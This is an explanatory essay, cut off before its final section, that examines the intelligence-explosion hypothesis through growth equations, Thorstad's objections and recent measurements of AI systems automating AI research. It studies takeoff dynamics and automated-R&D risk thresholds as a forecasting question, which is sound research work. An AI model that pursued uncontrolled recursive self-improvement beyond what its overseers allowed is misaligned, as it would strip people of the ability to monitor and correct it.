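In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the speed of the process explicit:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a system does its own research, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though this growth could be slow.

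Bostrom gets something faster by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Suppose that researchers working with constant effort double a system's intelligence every 18 months. They take it from 1 to 2 in the first period and from 2 to 4 in the next, so each unit now costs half as much effort. In other words, recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, where I is intelligence. Now suppose the system becomes able to contribute as much effort as the researchers, and that its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence while theirs stays fixed. In suitable units, the equation becomes

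dI/dt = I(c + I)

where c is the researchers' constant effort and I starts out equal to c. The first doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18.

MIRI notes that Bostrom offered the equations for illustration only, and that he expected the assumption about recalcitrance to fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. To follow the curve all the way, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves is necessary for any true singularity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, distinguishes three speeds of takeoff from human level to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate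 takeoff is much more likely in the real world than a slow one, but that claim needs evidence.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that growth in intelligence would then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take two decades to rise a thousandfold, which is slower than the growth most advocates describe.

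Thorstad begins by arguing that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs very strong evidence. In 1960, for example, a well-known model fitted a hyperbolic curve to past world population growth and implied an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion, and the UN projection he cites levels off at about eleven billion. This is a good warning against extending curves. But no measurement can settle how implausible a claim is before the evidence comes in, because that depends on the comparison one chooses. Someone who compares AI with other technologies will start out more sceptical than someone who compares it with the world economy, which has grown much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it.

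Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Doubling the capacity of computer chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

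Ideas do get harder to find, but the pace of progress also depends on how much research is being done. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and that it also doubles the amount of research AI systems do in a year. Each doubling would then take only three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling took three times as much research instead, it would take one and a half times as long as the one before. Both the growth in research needed and the growth in research done can be measured, at least roughly. The drug and chip figures cover only the growth in research needed, so they can't show that progress will slow once AI does the research.

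Another of Thorstad's reasons is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the other tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad first concludes from this that growth will slow, and later that a single bottleneck could "halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports only the first conclusion. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, which is one of the changes Altman said would count. Researchers can also measure how tight the limit is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces the disagreement to whether extra research labour can substitute for extra compute, or whether ideas always need testing in large experiments.

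Physical constraints will eventually stop growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat. Engineers know many of these limits precisely, but Thorstad needs one that takes effect before superintelligence, and the known ones don't obviously do so. Bostrom points out that light travels more than a million times faster than signals in the brain, so physics seems to leave much room above human level. Costs and building times more seriously constrain a takeoff of months, since a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

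The last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling that found performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

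This is the most original of the five, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also wrongly infers that if intelligence grows less than proportionately with hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of hardware, but if it grows with the square root, exponential hardware growth still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at half the rate.

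Thorstad asked defenders of the hypothesis for a measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet supplied one. In 2025 METR published a candidate, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had been doubling about every seven months. But a system that can handle tasks a thousand times longer is not obviously a thousand times more intelligent, let alone as far above people as people are above mice. Part of Thorstad's challenge therefore stands, because anyone who predicts an explosion on some measure also has to explain why that measure matters.

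### The Turing example and the case for low recalcitrance

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person "local rather than global" because it covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then but deny that they will stay high through dozens of generations. The subtitle of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), *A Roadmap Towards Reliable Recursive Self-Improvement*, sounds more optimistic, but the paper also warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

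Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could talk only about design ability, as his restated argument allows. The Turing example would then have to show that a small difference in people's design ability produced a large difference in the design ability of their machines. But Turing's machines could not design anything, and his work suggests his own design ability was far above average.

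These criticisms succeed, so the Turing example gives almost no support to the proportionality thesis. The thesis could still be true. It only has to hold for a limited number of generations, so evidence from several generations of AI models that helped build their successors would be much more relevant than anything from the 1940s.

Thorstad disputes five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe plausible improvements, namely refining the first brain emulation, giving a system more to read (such as the whole Library of Congress), and running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no sign that they would help enough. Later experience supports him on reading, since training models on much of the internet brought large gains but did not produce a superintelligence. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be all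 that is missing, and that progress might jump once a system's general reasoning became good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad says that these restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. *Superintelligence 6* raises similar doubts. It argues that unused stocks of hardware and data can be used up only once, and concludes that the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge rise in optimisation power.

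Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposed that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort per unit of improvement, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, and each doubling added twice as many transistors as the one before. Effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's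 equation would still produce a curve that goes to infinity.

So Thorstad's case against the model depends on his other point, that intelligence rose only by equal steps while transistor counts doubled. If so, each step took more effort than the last, recalcitrance was rising, and a self-improving system would eventually slow down. Hardware records alone cannot show which of the two accounts is right, because that depends on how intelligence is measured.

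### Replies to Thorstad

Some defenders have responded by arguing for a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, describe the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as a strong one and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

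Thorstad's arguments are much less effective against the weaker claims. A tenfold speed-up that lasted five years and then hit a bottleneck would compress fifty years of AI research into five, even though it would not be a singularity in his sense. Defenders can also avoid his questions about the scale of intelligence by counting research labour instead. If AI systems came to do a thousand times as much research as all human scientists, the consequences would be enormous even if no single system was a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

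Whether labour adds up in this way is disputed. On the forum where Kirk-Giannini posted the paper, a commenter objected to its default assumption that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, each as useful as a human one. The commenter wrote that human colleagues bring different training and ideas, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment in which a company can duplicate a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Each copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker candidates as it grows. The copies could then retrain and develop ideas of their own.

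The commenter agreed that the value of a few Avas would be roughly proportional to their number, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots. Both could be right, at different workforce sizes. Laboratories that run AI research agents could test this by giving the same open-ended research programme to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies of one agent, and comparing how much each group discovers.

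## How a self-improving process grows

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion take a side in the dispute over copies. They assume that running more copies of an AI researcher adds to research much as hiring more people does. Better software then lets the same chips run more researchers, who improve the software again. Many of these models reduce to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the ability of the AI systems on some scale, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, controls how much a rise in A speeds up the next rise. If p is 0, A rises at a constant speed. If p is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed at which it rises, and growth is exponential. If p is 2, doubling A makes it rise four times as fast.

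The dividing line is p = 1 because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is 1.2, that factor is about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and A passes every finite level before that total has elapsed. When p is 0.8, the factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

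Suppose three processes start at A = 1 with k at about 0.693, so that A would double in one year if its initial percentage growth rate stayed constant.

| Time to reach | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 21.5 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 107 years | 20 years | 6.8 years |
| Vertical asymptote | Never | Never | 7.2 years |

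*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that a process growing at least this fast, with p above 1, reaches its asymptote within 1/(k(p − 1)) years after A = 1. For p = 1.2 that is 1/(0.693 × 0.2), or 7.2 years. The paper also proves that there is no asymptote if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the asymptote exists for any p above 1 but moves further into the future as p falls towards 1. At p = 1.01 it is 144 years away, and a thousandfold gain takes 9.6 years, compared with 10.3 years at p = 0.99. Crossing p = 1 therefore makes little difference at first. For forecasting the next thousandfold gain, the difference between p = 1.01 and p = 1.2 matters much more than the difference between p = 0.99 and p = 1.01.

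### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology, and several recent models apply it to AI:

dA/dt = mL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and m is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

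The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by about a quarter each time A doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. Jones explained the exponential growth of the past by pointing out that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had also grown. AI could take over the role of population growth. Let A measure software efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems do per unit of compute, and let C be the amount of compute. If AI systems do all the research, labour is compute times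 efficiency, or L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = m(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = mC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, mC^λ is a constant, which can be called k. The result is the original growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the exponent by λ, but new ideas become harder to find, which lowers it by β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

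The same condition can be written in terms of returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ/A^β. If research effort grows steadily, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ each time effort doubles. For A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, A^β must rise by the same factor, so A doubles λ/β times. Therefore r = λ/β, and r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as p being above 1.

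If λ is 0.6, then β values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 produce the three exponents in the table, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and r is 1.5, 1 and 0.75. But p depends on β as well as r, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). With λ at 0.06 and β at 0.04, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.02, and the asymptote is 72 years away instead of 7.2. Measuring r can therefore show whether growth would accelerate, but not how sharply. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses r for the growth exponent, which is p here.

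### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Solomonoff (1985) had already described a similar feedback loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the total number of human and artificial researchers. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost therefore halves every two years. A fixed yearly budget also buys more artificial researchers each year, because they keep getting cheaper.

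If a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at starting prices, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff expected the equations to fail before reaching infinity, but thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely achievable in the 11-year case.

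In Jones's terms, this model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find. That is far too optimistic for computer chips, where the research effort behind each doubling has risen eighteenfold. But in an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists communicate mostly in words. If he was right, λ could exceed 1 for a large enough machine, which Jones's equation does not allow.

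In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed approaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought this assumption was too generous because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. When speed was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential. When computing power rose with the square of knowledge, as it would if better knowledge produced both faster computers and more of them, it again approached infinity in a finite time.

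Four years later Moravec looked at what lies between those cases. If dA/dt is proportional to A times its logarithm, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches an asymptote, so it remains finite at every date. This growth is a double exponential, in which the number of digits grows exponentially. For example, A might go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100,000,000, with the number of zeros doubling at each step and reaching 1,024 after ten steps.

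Ord describes one way this could happen. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this kind of curve. Although few people are more closely associated with the singularity, he doubted that there would be a mathematical one, because he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

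### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain helped with the next one immediately. In practice a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help to build its successor. Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of steps, each of which takes a certain generation time. He proves that such a process has an asymptote if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

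- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level.

If no generation can take less than three months, at most 40 generations fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain after ten years is finite, no matter how large the individual gains are. The total gain by any given date is also finite if generation times shrink towards zero too slowly. Suppose the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4, and the total time keeps rising without limit. If generation times shrink fast enough, the total gain can grow without limit in a finite time even when each gain is small. Each generation can add the same amount, or an amount that slowly diminishes, provided that the sum of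 the gains has no upper limit.

A simplified version of Solomonoff's model meets both conditions. Chalmers quotes it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who has since marked the article as obsolete. In the model, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the researchers. Once the researchers are AI systems running on those computers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

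Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing a new system always takes that long. If the researchers can't use their extra speed, they still achieve only one doubling per generation. If they can use all of it, researchers running 16 times as fast fit four years of work, and therefore two doublings, into three months.

| Months elapsed | Speed with no floor | Floor, one doubling per generation | Floor, all work used |
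|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Asymptote | 32 | 64 |
| 51 | – | 64 | 16,384 |
| 54 | – | 128 | A number with 621 digits |

With one doubling per generation, growth settles into an exponential that multiplies speed by 16 every year. By the end of the tenth year, speed has risen more than 500-million-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it 32-fold. The last column grows faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Such growth is physically absurd, so something other than generation time would have to stop it.

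Ord concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is an unusual case in the continuous equations, but becomes the normal result of accelerating self-improvement once the equations include the time each loop takes. He thinks a minimum loop time is particularly likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that manages its own tools, but they change so little of the system that the gains soon run out. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

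Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a different model, where gains take time to feed back into research. The model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If it is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. But however much research a laboratory does, the gain can multiply by no more than the reproduction number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it could at most quadruple in a year. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that AI is amplifying its own improvement.

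### Ceilings

The reproduction number can also fall. Burtsev considers a research approach with a finite frontier, where progress gets harder as the frontier gets closer. If the number starts at 4 and stays proportional to the remaining distance, it reaches 1 when three quarters of the distance has been covered. After that, each gain leads to a smaller one. A new approach could move the frontier and start the process again.

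Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might reach. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use compute much less efficiently than some other design. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, including knowledge that people never put into words. Energy and materials would eventually run short, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Even a perfect reasoner would need to do experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. An explosion might therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions starting from different systems might stop at different levels.

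Jafari and colleagues try to quantify physical limits using a facility's power supply, cooling and data-transfer speed. One is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At room temperature, this means a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, however good its chips are. This caps one kind of computing work but not ability, because better software might achieve more with each operation. Ruling out an asymptote also requires assuming a limit to how much ability software can get from a given amount of computing.

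Even so, Chalmers thinks speed and intelligence might both go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits. He would accept the name "singularity" for this even if neither became infinite.

The path Ord finds plausible has both a floor on generation time and a ceiling on ability. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the generations, and settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off. An observer in the accelerating phase who saw monthly growth rise from 10% to 20% and then 30% might wrongly expect an asymptote. The curve would not have one even if that pattern continued for ever. Measurements over a limited period give evidence about the curve's later shape but can't settle it, because the generation time or the returns to research could change afterwards.

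### More labour or more intelligence

The choice of scale is less of a problem here than it was for Chalmers's argument. If ability goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date. As Ord points out, people who disagree about whether progress is exponential can therefore still agree about whether it has an asymptote.

This does not work for a scale that has a maximum. If the average time between an AI system's mistakes goes to infinity, its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord makes the same point about METR's measure of task length, where an infinite result would show perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of tasks rather than infinite intelligence. The capability scale that Jafari and colleagues adopt measures how close a system's errors are to the lowest achievable level. It therefore also has a maximum, and the infinite growth in their theorems could not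 occur on it.

Software efficiency has a different problem as a measure, because it can rise without each AI researcher becoming more intelligent. In the derivation from Jones's equation, a rise in A means that the same chips do more research. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since the number of AI researchers grows. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more useful. But the models don't show whether intelligence would rise, or by how much.

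Chalmers likewise treats an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent. He imagines systems that become twice as fast and 10% more intelligent after every two years of their own work. Infinitely many generations would then fit within four years. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years end, the systems would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

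Tadepalli notes that a model like Jones's, which treats labour as a single quantity, also implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. Capability then determines how many of the tasks AI can perform, and efficiency determines how much research it does on them.

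Tasks that only people can do limit the whole process, even if AI labour on the rest is unlimited. Under Tadepalli's figure for how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another, automating half the tasks could multiply total research output by at most about six, and automating 90% of them by at most about 370. If extra work on one task could not make up for less on another at all, automating 90% could multiply output by at most ten, which matches Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic. These limits assume a fixed number of human researchers, who all move to the tasks that AI cannot do.

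An explosion in this model requires progress in both efficiency and capability, each with its own version of r, which must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do hold research back. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more of the tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments could prevent an explosion even if both values of r were above 1.

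## Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

Researchers have to measure the value of r for AI research, because the equations only show what would follow from a given value. To do that, they need to know how much of the research AI systems do and how much that work improves the next systems. They have decent evidence on the first question and much weaker evidence on the second.

### How much of the research AI does

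Anthropic estimated that AI systems did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. To make the estimate, it sorted its work on models into 378 categories. As Tadepalli explains, it weighted each category by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 26% is mostly routine engineering or includes decisions about what to study, which would matter more for a feedback loop.

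The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate from the eightfold rise how much research as a whole has sped up, though some colleagues dispute his analysis. A reader of the analysis pointed out that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise means that one of these assumptions is wrong, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

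METR's longer record tracks the length of task that the best systems complete half the time. That length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Chan, Winter and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In 2023 the best systems could only do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, but they now complete some that take hours or days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so the trend is becoming less certain.

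Good researchers also have a sense of which experiments are worth running. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. AI systems working on their own have also found better solutions than experts to one AI safety research problem. Another automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

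### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than before. METR tested this in its assessment of Anthropic, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'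 are.

It is also unclear whether the rise is a trend or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, which should keep producing gains.

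Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

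Even a real doubling of the pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute was still growing. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without any growth in compute, and whether it could depends on several frictions.

### Diminishing returns

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented that ideas have been getting harder to find in agriculture, chips and drugs. The same could happen in AI software, but an intelligence explosion could still occur if r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in this way, and gives a range of 1 to 4 for r.

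Others have made narrower estimates from particular fields. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, compared progress with the number of people publishing research. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought studied computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
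| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. This is the most relevant field, but the estimate is probably biased upward because compute grew rapidly during the years it covers, and some software improvements help only when compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain was independent of scale. If compute stopped growing, scale-dependent gains would be harder to find.

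Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools. They also measure how efficiently a laboratory can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the laboratory can run one. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and no other friction mattered. Averaged over three fields, the estimates are 1.40 for the returns to adding researchers (λ) and 1.01 for ideas getting harder to find (β). Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

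A λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Chan, Winter and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a friction, and duplication would keep λ below 1. The calculation is quite sensitive to this:

| Assumption | λ | β | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their averages | 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 months |
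| Same r of 1.39, no duplication | 1 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| r of 1.07, no duplication | 1 | 0.93 | About two quadrillion-fold | 7.6 years |

With r at 1.39, the explosion would be slower but still dramatic. With r only slightly above 1, at 1.07, progress would still meet the definition of an explosion, but it would accelerate so gradually that it would almost certainly reach some limit before becoming ten times as fast.

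### Compute for experiments

The number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the supply of chips they need to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Their estimates range from not at all to fairly easily.

The dispute is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run 100 tests a month on models a hundredth the size of its largest one, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. If the tests can stay the same size, each needs a tenth as much computing power and the laboratory can run 1,000 a month. But if the largest model grows tenfold and the tests have to grow with it, the laboratory can still run only 100, even though it might have ten times as many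 AI researchers by then.

Chan, Winter and colleagues read the limited data as showing that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if tests have to grow in proportion, but nobody has established that they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they already extrapolate successfully from very small models to much larger ones. AI researchers might also get better at extrapolating or at choosing tests, which would let them get more out of a fixed supply of chips.

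### Data and training time

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028, according to a projection that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite. Human experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. AI companies have worked around these limits in mathematics and coding by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change code and quickly measure the effect, but it is less suited to biology, where feedback may come from slow and expensive experiments. The data shortage might therefore do less to stop an explosion in AI research than to narrow the range of abilities it produced.

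Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Ord's analysis of generation time showed that a minimum time per generation would prevent a vertical asymptote but could still allow very fast growth. Laboratories can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods would let them reach a given level of ability sooner. There is no direct evidence of how much progress either could produce.

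### The tasks left to people

Thorstad's warning about bottlenecks applies with most force to work that AI can't do. Tadepalli's model gives a formula for the limit. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and there is an unlimited supply of AI labour, total research output can be at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. The number σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0, it doesn't help at all. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is then 1/0.1, or 10. Tadepalli's main figure for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent 1/0.39, or about 2.56. Ten to that power is about 366.

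| Tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 5.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times | 59 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 366 times | 760,000 times |

The columns cover the range of σ that Tadepalli considers plausible, so the limit at 90% could be anywhere from 10 to 760,000. The value 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, but nobody has measured σ for AI research itself.

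Anthropic's figures are weak evidence that σ is above 0. If its models now improve twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times its earlier level, or by a factor of about 1.7. With 26% of the work automated and σ at 0, AI could raise the pace by a factor of at most 1.4. The comparison is rough, because AI also helps people with the other 74% of the work, and the pace at which models improve isn't the same as research output.

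Davidson and colleagues have shown in a separate model that automation can produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. But they show only that this is possible, and there is little evidence about which research tasks will take longest to automate.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

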